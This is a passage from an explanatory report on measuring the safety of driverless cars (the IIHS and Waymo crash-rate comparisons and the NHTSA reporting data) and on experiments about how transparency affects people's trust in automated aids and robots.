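The 3/*n* rule assumes a constant failure rate, but developers keep updating their systems to add features or correct faults, as Waymo did after its 2026 recalls. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, considers this problem from an insurer's perspective. Last year's claims are a good guide to this year's for human drivers, because they change slowly as a population, but each software release can change the risk in every car at once.

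Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles without a death, spread equally over ten software releases. If nothing important changed between releases, the upper bound on the death rate is 6 per 100 million miles. If each release counts as a new driver, the latest one has only 5 million miles and its bound is 60. Pooling all the miles ignores any effect the updates had on safety. But counting only the latest release's miles discards most of the evidence, even though the cars probably still have the same sensors and much of the same code.

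Bayesian methods give a result between these extremes. They combine a release's own record with the average for all releases, and give its own record more weight as evidence builds up. In the simplest version of Jang's model, this weight is:

*Z* = *N*τ² / (*N*τ² + 1)

Jang derives the formula for cities, but it works the same way for releases. *N* is the number of crashes a release has had, and τ is how much releases typically differ from one another (0.2 means by about 20 percent). Suppose past releases averaged 1.2 crashes per million miles and the new one has had 25 crashes at a rate of 2 per million. With τ at 0.2, *Z* is one half, and the estimate is about 1.55, roughly midway between the two rates. With only one crash at the same rate, *Z* would be 0.04 and the estimate would still be close to 1.2.

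Jang applied a fuller model to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas, over about 116 million miles. The weight on each city's own record was 0.12 to 0.46, so even these cities' estimates relied heavily on data from the other cities. Sharing data across cities predicted crashes decisively better than modeling each city separately.

The choice of τ strongly affects the predictions, and the data may not be enough to determine it. Under a common default assumption, Jang's predictions for new cities ranged over several orders of magnitude, so Jang adopted a narrower assumption. For software, this assumption is that the next update will resemble past ones. If an update introduces a serious fault of a new kind, miles driven on earlier versions will make it look safer than it is until crashes accumulate. Rerunning the simulation suite on each release gives some protection by testing the assumption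 before the release reaches the road.

### The US federal reporting order

Most public information about driverless crashes in the United States comes from the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, issued in 2021. The order requires companies to report crashes in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. Each report contains standard fields, such as injury severity and whether an airbag deployed, and the company's narrative of the crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes the order in detail.

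NHTSA mainly wanted to find defects that call for a recall, so until June 2025 it required companies to report any physical contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that cause injuries or damage above a set amount, often $1,000, and they frequently don't report even those. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal estimate that more than half of all crashes, and about a third of crashes with injuries, are never reported to the police.

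Comparing these two sources directly would therefore make driverless cars look far worse than they are. The amended order of June 2025 brought the damage threshold closer to the one for police reports, so a drop in the number of reports after that date may come partly from the new rule.

### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

Teoh and colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American insurers. They released their study in July 2026 and have submitted it to a journal. It covers reports from July 2021 to December 2024, and their main task was deciding which reports to compare with crashes of human-driven vehicles.

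| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports filed under the federal order | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 738 |
| Crashes with a usable narrative | 736 |
| Police-reportable, or perhaps police-reportable | 159 |
| Waymo vehicles only | 89 |
| Waymo vehicles with no human driver in the car | 64 |

Duplicate reports were common because companies sent updates and two companies sometimes had to report the same crash. General Motors, for example, filed copies of the reports from its subsidiary Cruise.

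To decide whether a crash was police-reportable, the researchers read its narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They always counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but usually not those in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each decision, and they discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 25 of the 64 crashes they counted and "maybe" for the other 39.

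The human benchmark uses about 900,000 vehicle involvements in police-reported crashes, taken from state databases, and 222 billion miles of driving, taken from federal estimates. It excludes freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study period. Waymo supplied the figure for its own cars, about 50 million driverless miles.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
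|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo and human drivers divided their miles differently across the cities, which could distort the total. At the human crash rate for each city, Waymo would have had about 192 crashes. It had 64, a third of that, so the distortion is small.

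### How firm the 68 percent is

Even if every crash were coded correctly, chance would affect the count of 64, because a fleet with constant underlying risk has more crashes in some periods than in others. The 95 percent range for the expected number is about 49 to 82 crashes, or 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles. That puts Waymo's rate between 60 and 76 percent below the human rate, so chance alone does not explain the difference.

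The same calculation shows that two crashes in Austin are too few to establish whether Waymo's crash rate there is above or below the human rate. The range is about 0.24 to 7.2 crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 87 percent below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. In San Francisco, where Waymo had 25 crashes, the upper end of the range is only just below the human rate.

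Smaller categories have the same problem:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Compared with human drivers | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo hits the vehicle ahead | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Another vehicle hits Waymo from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 85% lower | 60% to 94% lower |
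| Collision with a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |
| Any crash with a known injury | 14 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |

Nobody died in any of the reported crashes, but this is weak evidence. At the human rate in the study, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a 33 percent chance of none.

The researchers' judgement in classifying crashes could affect the result more than chance. If they had counted only the 25 definite crashes, Waymo's rate would have been 88 percent below the human rate. If they had counted all 372 Waymo driverless crashes left after the other exclusions, it would have been 83 percent above. The two rates would be equal if about 139 of the 308 crashes they rejected were in fact reportable. The researchers read every narrative, so they seem unlikely to have made that many mistakes, but the size of Waymo's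 advantage is less certain than its existence.

Teoh and colleagues checked their decisions against signs of police involvement in the federal data. They found such signs in 68 percent of the crashes coded "yes", 42 percent of those coded "maybe" and 16 percent of those coded "no". They conclude that their count is probably too high, which would make the study unfair to Waymo. But "no" is by far the largest group, so these percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement among the 736, compared with the 159 they counted. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the count rises from 64 to about 83 and Waymo's advantage shrinks to 59 percent. That may be too harsh, since police can attend a crash without filing a report.

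The human drivers also drove on a different mix of roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes the miles driven at each speed limit, so researchers cannot correct for this. In San Francisco, this difference may make Waymo look worse, because it drove mostly in the dense city, while the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas.

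Of the 64 Waymo cars in the study, 31 were also empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 25 of 31 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 involving occupied cars. Empty cars reduce injuries, but this does not show that the software drives better. The 81 percent reduction in injury crashes combines the effect of empty cars with any improvement in driving, while the overall crash rate is less sensitive to whether cars are occupied.

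The human crash rate also includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues think this is a reasonable baseline, although a fleet with a lower rate is not necessarily safe.

### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's researchers avoid much of the judgement about minor crashes by mainly counting injuries and deployed airbags, which are easier to recognise. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving. According to Waymo's summary, the driverless cars had injury crashes at intersections 96 percent less often, crashes that injured pedestrians 92 percent less often, and crashes that injured cyclists or motorcyclists 82 percent less often. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85 percent reduction in suspected serious injuries.

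Waymo updates these comparisons on a public page. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in five metropolitan areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

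The figure for serious injuries corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo says it still has driven too few miles to report statistically significant results for deaths alone.

Waymo's figures show almost the same reduction in injury crashes as the 81 percent that Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found. The IIHS rates are 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, both less than half of Waymo's own figures. Waymo counts every alleged injury in its own crashes. It also raises the human rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to police, and gives more weight to the human record in the areas where its cars drive most.

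These adjustments are reasonable and have a large effect. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction in injuries would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's page and 1.27 in the IIHS study. Unreported crashes explain only a factor of about 1.5, so much of the remaining difference probably comes from comparing Waymo with people who drive on the same crowded streets. An outsider who wants to challenge Waymo's results should probably start with this location adjustment. Waymo publishes the data needed to repeat it.

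Waymo also answers the objection about empty cars by saying that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. It does not adjust the human benchmark for airbag deployments to account for unreported crashes, because it has no estimate of how many there are, so the benchmark is more likely to be too low than too high. The 82 percent reduction in airbag deployments suggests that most of the reduction in injuries comes from fewer or gentler collisions.

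It is easy to make a driverless fleet look worse than it is by comparing its crashed vehicles per mile with the national number of crashes per mile, since one crash often involves several vehicles. In 2022, Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That makes 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so researchers have to compare its rate with 3.3. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would be safer than average, although it would look worse next to 1.9.

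Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. Jang's paper on pricing describes a study by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), which covers 25.3 million Waymo miles with nine claims for property damage and two for injury. The claim rates were 88 percent lower for property damage and 92 percent lower for injury than those of human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, the rates were 86 and 90 percent lower. Waymo worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on this research, so the study is not fully independent of Waymo.

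*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles so far, and its mileage does not separate occupied cars from empty ones. These gaps limit how widely the results apply, but they would not make a fleet with average human crash rates look five times safer on city streets.

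Waymo pools every driverless mile since the service began, across all software releases, because smaller groups of miles would give less certain results. But a cumulative figure changes slowly when something goes wrong. Suppose the cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over their first 220 million miles, and a bad update then raised the rate to 1.0 for the next 51 million. The overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 84 to 82 percent. Someone deciding whether to ride today would learn more from the last three months than from the total. Waymo's fleet now drives enough for a three-month figure to be useful, since it added over 90 million miles in the first half of 2026.

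### Which crashes happen, and what the narratives leave out

Researchers need mileage data to compare crash rates, but they can compare the mix of crash types without it. The preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) does this for every company that files federal reports, comparing 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes that human drivers reported to the police. Most of the comparisons use only driverless cars. A language model sorted the crash narratives into types.

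Two differences remained under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang used. Collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. Single-vehicle crashes made up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share. Because these are shares of each group's crashes, they don't show which group crashes more often.

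The result for single-vehicle crashes is better supported than the result for turns across another vehicle's path. Jang checked the single-vehicle result against the standard fields in the reports and found that the model's mistakes had made the difference look smaller than it was. The fields do not contain enough detail to check the result for turns in the same way. Overall, the model matched the fields on crash type only 74 percent of the time.

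In rear-end crashes among human drivers, there is one striking vehicle for every struck vehicle, a ratio of 1. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.12, or about one striking vehicle for every eight struck. This could mean that the cars rarely run into anyone, or that they brake abruptly and other drivers run into them. The Autoware car had the second problem in simulation when it pulled away too cautiously. The IIHS rates help to separate the two explanations, because they show that Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle ahead and give no sign that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars more often than they hit human drivers. However, a driverless car has less control over the vehicle behind it than over its distance from the one ahead, and on Waymo's own page front-to-rear collisions account for almost half of the injury crashes and show the smallest significant reduction, 48 percent.

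Jang also measured the effect of empty cars. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 28 percent of those involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving human-driven cars. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. The adjustment is imperfect because cars carrying passengers may drive on different routes and at different times from cars on their way to pick them up.

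The preprint is most useful as a warning about the narratives, which the companies write themselves. Using all reports from 2021 to 2026, Jang looked for crashes where a standard field recorded something serious but the model, reading only the narrative, judged the crash too minor for the police. In nearly all of these cases, the narrative did not mention the serious fact:

| Fact recorded in a standard field | Crashes | Judged too minor because the narrative left it out |
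|---|---|---|
| An injury | 241 | 18 (7.5%) |
| A deployed airbag | 112 | 20 (17.9%) |
| A police agency | 512 | 237 (46.3%) |

Teoh and colleagues also relied heavily on narratives, although they took airbag data from the standard fields. Facts missing from the narratives could therefore have led them to reject some crashes that the police knew about, as their own check on police involvement suggests. Companies had also redacted at least part of nearly every narrative, and sometimes all of it.

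A narrative can also influence which vehicle a reader thinks hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model's answer matched the record in only 7. Jang had instructed it to consider only the contact and ignore blame. Human readers might do better, but neither study tested this. A tester who needs to know what happened should therefore start with the recorded facts and treat the company's account as one party's description.

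Even the standard fields in crash reports are easy to misread. Companies often tow an automated car because a sensor has lost its calibration, so a tow is not reliable evidence of severe damage. Reports list 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators also describe driverless trips differently. Waymo enters "none" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered "remote". A researcher who searches for "none" will find crashes that are 99.8 percent Waymo's and might mistake them for the whole industry's.

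### Why nobody can rank the other operators

The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates per mile.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 crashes in the IIHS data that were or may have been police-reportable. Its crash rate would be 5 per million miles, worse than the human average, if its cars drove 2 million miles in that period, but 1 per million, better than Waymo's, if they drove 10 million. Cruise had 41 such crashes in driverless operation before it stopped that service in October 2023. The researchers thought the Cruise car was or may have been the main cause in 22 percent of them, compared with 16 percent for Waymo. These percentages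 do not measure how often each company's cars crashed per mile.

Companies need to report miles driven with and without a person at the wheel separately, not just as a total, because that person may prevent crashes. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, location and type of operation. They also want reports to distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who only gives it advice, because a crash under remote steering would partly reflect human driving.

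They consider their method unsustainable because three people cannot read every narrative as fleets grow. The number of reports has risen sharply, and about two thirds of the incidents that Jang collected happened after 2024. Waymo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it supports a standard reporting system for the industry, including airbag deployments and a common injury scale. If every operator also reported its mileage, researchers could calculate crash rates as soon as each month's reports arrived. Until then, Waymo's results are evidence only about its own cars on the streets where they have driven, and a city considering another company's robotaxis would have to ask that company for its mileage.

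## Experiments on how transparency changes people's trust

A crash record like Waymo's measures how trustworthy a system has been over millions of miles, but not whether its users know when to rely on it. Psychologists study this by giving volunteers a machine that is sometimes wrong, varying what the volunteers know about it, and recording when they follow its advice. Lyons and colleagues cite several such experiments in support of transparency, although at least one gives it only mixed support.

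### Measuring calibration

How often people accept a machine's recommendations measures how much they trust it, but not whether their trust is calibrated. Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. Ann accepts all 100. Ben accepts the 80 right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. If Ben finds the right answer each time he rejects a recommendation, he makes 90 correct decisions to Ann's 80, even though he trusts the machine less.

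Ben does better because of which recommendations he rejects, not because he rejects more of them. Cara also accepts 90, but she picks them at random. Dan has read that the machine is right 80 percent of the time, so he accepts 80 at random. If rejecting a right recommendation always leads to a mistake, the four users can expect these results:

| User | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones rejected | Correct decisions |
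|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Ben | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Cara | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 | 74 |
| Dan | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |

Dan does worst of all, even though his trust exactly matches the machine's average reliability. Calibrated trust has to follow the machine's reliability in each situation, so researchers need to count right and wrong recommendations separately. A simple score is the percentage of right recommendations a user accepts minus the percentage of wrong ones. Ben scores 100 − 50 = 50, and the other three score zero because they can't tell a right recommendation from a wrong one. Ann still outperforms Cara and Dan, because a user who can't tell the difference should accept everything from a machine that is usually right. Researchers therefore also need to know whether a user's general willingness to accept advice suits the machine.

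Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) sort users' decisions similarly in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Besides misuse and disuse, they distinguish proper use (accepting accurate advice) and "proper disuse" (overriding inaccurate advice and correcting it). They add the case in which the user rejects bad advice and then makes a different mistake. If Ben did this with four of the ten wrong recommendations he rejected, he would make 86 correct decisions.

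People who learn more about an unreliable machine should trust it less, so Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency. An experiment that reports only higher trust therefore does not show whether the transparency helped.

### Stating how reliable an aid is

Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands found a way to measure whether people rely on an aid too much or too little. Bryant (2009) describes their method and results in *Combat Identification (15au)*, his summary of a Canadian defence project. The aid simulated a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

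The method uses signal detection theory, which describes a person's decisions with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the person tells enemies from friends. Response bias is how much evidence the person needs before shooting. The theory also gives the best possible bias once the experimenter has fixed the proportion of enemies and the cost of each mistake. If everyone is either an enemy or a friend, a soldier should shoot only when:

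P(evidence | enemy) / P(evidence | friend) > [P(friend) / P(enemy)] × [cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy]

Suppose 80 percent of the people who do not reply are enemies, and shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy. The threshold on the right-hand side is then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the soldier should shoot unless what he sees is more than four times as likely for a friend as for an enemy. If only 60 percent are enemies, the threshold rises to 0.67. If 80 percent are enemies but shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, the threshold is 2.5, and the soldier should hold fire unless what he sees is more than 2.5 times as likely for an enemy as for a friend.

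The experimenter works out each participant's actual threshold from how often they shoot enemies and how often they shoot friends. If both kinds of error carry equal penalties and 80 percent of targets are enemies, a participant whose threshold is 1 ignores what the missing reply reveals and relies on the aid too little, while one whose threshold is 0.05 relies on it too much. The method works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the penalties, but is harder to apply in the field, where people may disagree about how serious each error is.

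Wang and colleagues tested whether telling people an aid's reliability leads them to rely on it appropriately. Without this information, participants had difficulty estimating the reliability. Those who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, so a mistaken estimate could lead to either misuse or disuse. When participants were told the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. Of the findings Lyons and colleagues cite, this one supports them most directly, because the researchers compared what people did with what they should have done.

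The result also depends on someone knowing how reliable the aid is. An experimenter can program an aid to be wrong a fifth of the time, but the makers of the bridge drone would have to measure its failure rate in fog and update the figure regularly. A single average could also lead an operator to act like Dan. In the Canadian experiment, the reliability figure helped because participants could combine it with what they saw of each person.

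In a later experiment from the same project, the researchers compared showing the aid's identification and its reliability in one graphic with showing them separately. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the combined display. They also became better at telling enemies from friends when the graphic faded as reliability fell.

Information can change people's willingness to act without helping them choose correctly. In another part of the project, 28 Canadian reservists each patrolled a simulated village and met 48 people. When their instructions warned of a general threat, they reported more enemies. However, they were not significantly better at spotting real ones, and they mistook slightly more friends and civilians for enemies. A vague warning that a drone "may be less reliable today" could affect its operator similarly.

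### Asking people whether they trust a machine

Many experiments use questionnaires to measure trust, but people's answers don't always match their behaviour. In the Canadian project, changing how participants activated the aid and how it presented feedback affected their trust, but generally did not affect how much they relied on the aid. A researcher using only the questionnaires would have overestimated the practical effect of these changes.

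A single trust score can also hide different attitudes. Suppose a questionnaire has two items, "the system is reliable" and "I am wary of the system", each rated from 1 to 7. An operator who answers 6 and 5 thinks the machine is good but watches it closely. Another who answers 4 and 3 has no strong view. After the negative item is reverse-scored, as is usual, both operators average 4.5. For this reason, researchers at the Army Research Laboratory (2024) used 503 completed copies of a standard trust questionnaire, from 91 participants in six similar experiments, to test whether trust and distrust are separate factors.

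### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

Telling people why a machine fails can make them trust it more, even when they should not. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and reported whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present.

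The students first assumed that the aid was reliable. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, which is disuse. Explaining why the aid might err prevented this distrust and made the students rely on the aid more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

Whether such an explanation helps depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose a student working alone judges 75 of 100 slides correctly. If the aid is right on 90, an explanation that persuades the student to follow the aid adds 15 correct answers. If the aid is right on only 60, the same explanation results in 15 fewer, though it might be perfectly accurate in both cases.

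Lyons and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that information about how a tool works helps users calibrate their trust. The results partly support that claim. The explanation corrected an excessive loss of trust in good aids, but it also raised trust in bad ones. To improve calibration, an explanation has to increase acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice.

To help people trust a machine only when it is reliable, an explanation probably has to help them predict when it will fail. Telling the bridge drone's operators that its cameras detect cables at only 6 metres in thick fog helps them know when to expect a mistake, while telling them only that image processing is difficult gives them a reason to forgive every mistake. A trainer could test an explanation by checking whether operators who have heard it rely on the drone less in fog but just as much in clear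 air.

### The situation awareness-based agent transparency model

The model that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 sets out what an operator needs to know about an intelligent agent, meaning a program that plans and acts towards goals. It builds on Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together, and predict what will happen next. Chen and colleagues identify three corresponding levels of information about the agent:

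- Level 1 covers its current state, goals and intentions, and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers its reasons for those actions and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty of the prediction.

In the bridge example, a level 1 display would show that the drone plans to inspect the next cable at 5 metres per second. Level 2 would add that the fog limits detection to 6 metres and that the drone needs 5.6 metres to stop. Level 3 might add an estimate that the drone has a 70 percent chance of inspecting the remaining 26 cables before rush hour. Lyons's facets cover more subjects, including the state of the human, but the three levels are easier to test because an experimenter can add them to a display one at a time.

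An operator need not go through the levels in order. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an emergency, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough for a good decision. They also expected that more information would take more effort to read. A designer can reduce this effort by having the machine calculate the chance of success and by combining related information in one graphic.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested different levels of transparency with people who managed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, one block at each level of transparency. In each block, the agent's first choice was wrong on three missions because its calculations left out information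 such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports. A participant who always took the first choice would have been right on 15 of the 24 missions.

Mercado and colleagues found that performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with transparency. Workload did not rise, whether they measured it objectively or asked participants about it, and participants took no longer to respond. By contrast, earlier research had found that the benefits of transparency came with more work and slower responses.

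Trust rose even though the agent made just as many mistakes at every level of transparency. One possible explanation is that people can reasonably trust a fallible agent more when they are better at catching its mistakes. Suppose a participant always chooses correctly when the agent is right, and catches three of its nine mistakes with a sparse display and six with a detailed one. The number of correct decisions rises from 18 to 21, so working with the agent has become safer. The improvement in performance supports this explanation, but trust ratings alone could not distinguish reasonable trust from the misplaced trust that Dzindolet and colleagues found.

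The type of mistake may also matter. If an agent has left out the commander's intent, an operator who knows that intent and can see the agent's reasons has a good chance of noticing. Seeing the bridge drone's reasons would not help with the green-coated cables that its cameras miss, because nobody knows about them and the reasons would look sound.

### Uncertainty and workload

Experiments on showing a machine's uncertainty have had mixed results. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that adding uncertainty to the interface did not raise trust further. An honest statement of uncertainty should lower trust in some situations, so this result isn't necessarily a failure. Chen and colleagues also conclude from participants' own ratings that transparency does not have to increase workload.

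People can dislike a display that helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) describes an interface for managing unmanned vehicles and its evaluation through brief exposures to the display, a focus group and an experiment. When the interface showed uncertainty, usability seemed to fall, but operators performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface. A company that had only held the focus group might have removed useful information.

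The findings suggest that a good display can add information without noticeably increasing an operator's workload in a simulated mission. They do not rule out an increase for a tired operator, who may have less attention to spare than a volunteer in a short experiment.

The DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, counted only five early studies that compared levels of transparency, including the one by Mercado and colleagues. Jessie Chen, who led the work on the model, co-wrote at least one of the others, so the evidence was not fully independent of the model's developers.

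People may also care less about a machine's explanation than about whether the machine works. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* draws this tentative conclusion from joint research by its laboratory and the University of Central Florida. If so, a clear account of the bridge drone's reasoning won't make up for a collision the crew has just seen.

### Apologies from an evacuation robot

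Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, studied what a robot can do to regain people's trust. Volunteers explored a simulated office online. A robot led each person to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route through another room. Then a fire alarm sounded, and the person had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while an ordinary sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

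One bad experience made people much less likely to follow the robot. In the emergency, 71 percent of people followed it if it had led them to the meeting room by a direct route, compared with 24 percent if it had taken a roundabout one. Nearly everyone who had taken the direct route thought the robot had guided them well, but only 36 percent of those who had taken the roundabout route did.

The researchers then tested whether a message could restore trust after the roundabout route. The robot displayed its message either on arrival at the meeting room or during the emergency:

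| Message | Timing | People analysed | Significantly more followers than with no message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to be a better guide next time | On arrival | 25 | No |
| Apology for taking so long | On arrival | 34 | No |
| Promise to be a better guide this time | During emergency | 33 | Yes |
| Apology for taking so long | During emergency | 34 | Yes |
| "This exit is closer." | During emergency | 41 | Yes |
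| Empty speech bubble | During emergency | 38 | No |

The messages that worked brought the number of people who followed the robot back to about the level for the robot that had taken the direct route. The empty speech bubble did not, so the successful messages did more than draw attention to the robot. Robinette and colleagues suspect that a promise about "next time" is weak because there may never be one, whereas a promise about "this time" concerns a decision the person is making now. In *When Should a Robot Apologize*, Nayyar and Wagner (2018) later investigated why the timing mattered.

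The late promise worked significantly better than the early one, but the difference between the late and early apologies was not significant. The early messages may have had a moderate effect that the experiment missed. If the early promise had raised the proportion of followers from 24 to 40 percent, the experiment, with groups of 25 and 58 people, would have had only about a 30 percent chance of detecting the increase.

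Robinette and colleagues report a chi-square value below 0.0001 for the difference between 71 and 24 percent. A value that small would mean almost no difference, and their figures produce a value of about 26. The percentages alone show a large difference between the two routes, but the printed statistics are a poor basis for deciding whether the early messages had a small effect.

The researchers excluded another 131 people, 29 percent of those otherwise eligible, for failing a check on whether they remembered the robot's message. This makes sense in a study of how messages work, but people in a real fire may ignore or forget a message. The messages would probably have less effect, on average, on the people in a building than on the attentive people in the analysis.

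The experiment measured how much people trusted the robot, not whether their trust was warranted. The two nearest exits were about the same distance away, so following the robot was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The promise and the apology gave people no evidence that the robot had improved. The message "This exit is closer" sounded like evidence but was not necessarily true. Participants accepted it without checking, and with 30 seconds to escape they had little chance to check.

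Robinette and colleagues conclude that a robot should wait to apologize for a mistake until the next time it needs someone's trust. That advice is useful if the robot is reliable and the mistake was rare. If the robot is still unreliable, a well-timed apology will encourage misuse when a wrong decision could be fatal. A maker should therefore have to show that the robot has become dependable before programming it to win back trust.

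In a later analysis, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI) combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared a trust repair strategy with no repair. According to UMSI's summary, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, some strategies worked better than others, but they had limited success in restoring people's belief that the robot was trustworthy.

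People can also make the opposite mistake and follow a robot they have already seen fail. Nayyar and Wagner note that Wagner's group studied such overtrust with a physical robot. In the online experiment, by contrast, most people abandoned the robot after one poor performance. How people respond online to a robot taking a detour may not predict what they would do in a real corridor with an alarm sounding. Designers of evacuation robots have to plan for both overtrust and refusal to follow a good robot.

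### Pilots and systems that rarely act

The F-16's ground collision system acts too rarely for most pilots to judge it from their own experience. Suppose a pilot makes 200 flights a year, and the system intervenes needlessly once in 1,000 flights and saves an aircraft once in 100,000. The pilot would have an 18 percent chance of a needless intervention during the year and a 0.2 percent chance of being saved. Personal experience would then make a valuable system look like a nuisance, so pilots would need to see the record of the whole fleet.

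Chen and colleagues use earlier work by Meyer and colleagues to describe two parts of trust in such a system, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when a warning appears, as when a pilot lets the F-16 finish its automatic recovery. Reliance, in this narrow sense, means taking no precautions when there is no warning, as when the pilot flies closer to the ground than before because no warning has appeared.

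For a last-resort system, high compliance and low reliance are probably best. Pilots get the system's full benefit if they keep it switched on and fly as carefully as before, but lose some of that benefit if they begin to take more risks. Pilots in either group might give the same answer to "Do you trust the system?", so a field study should also record how often pilots switch the system off and whether they fly lower after it is installed. Flight data could provide this information without asking pilots to judge their own behaviour.

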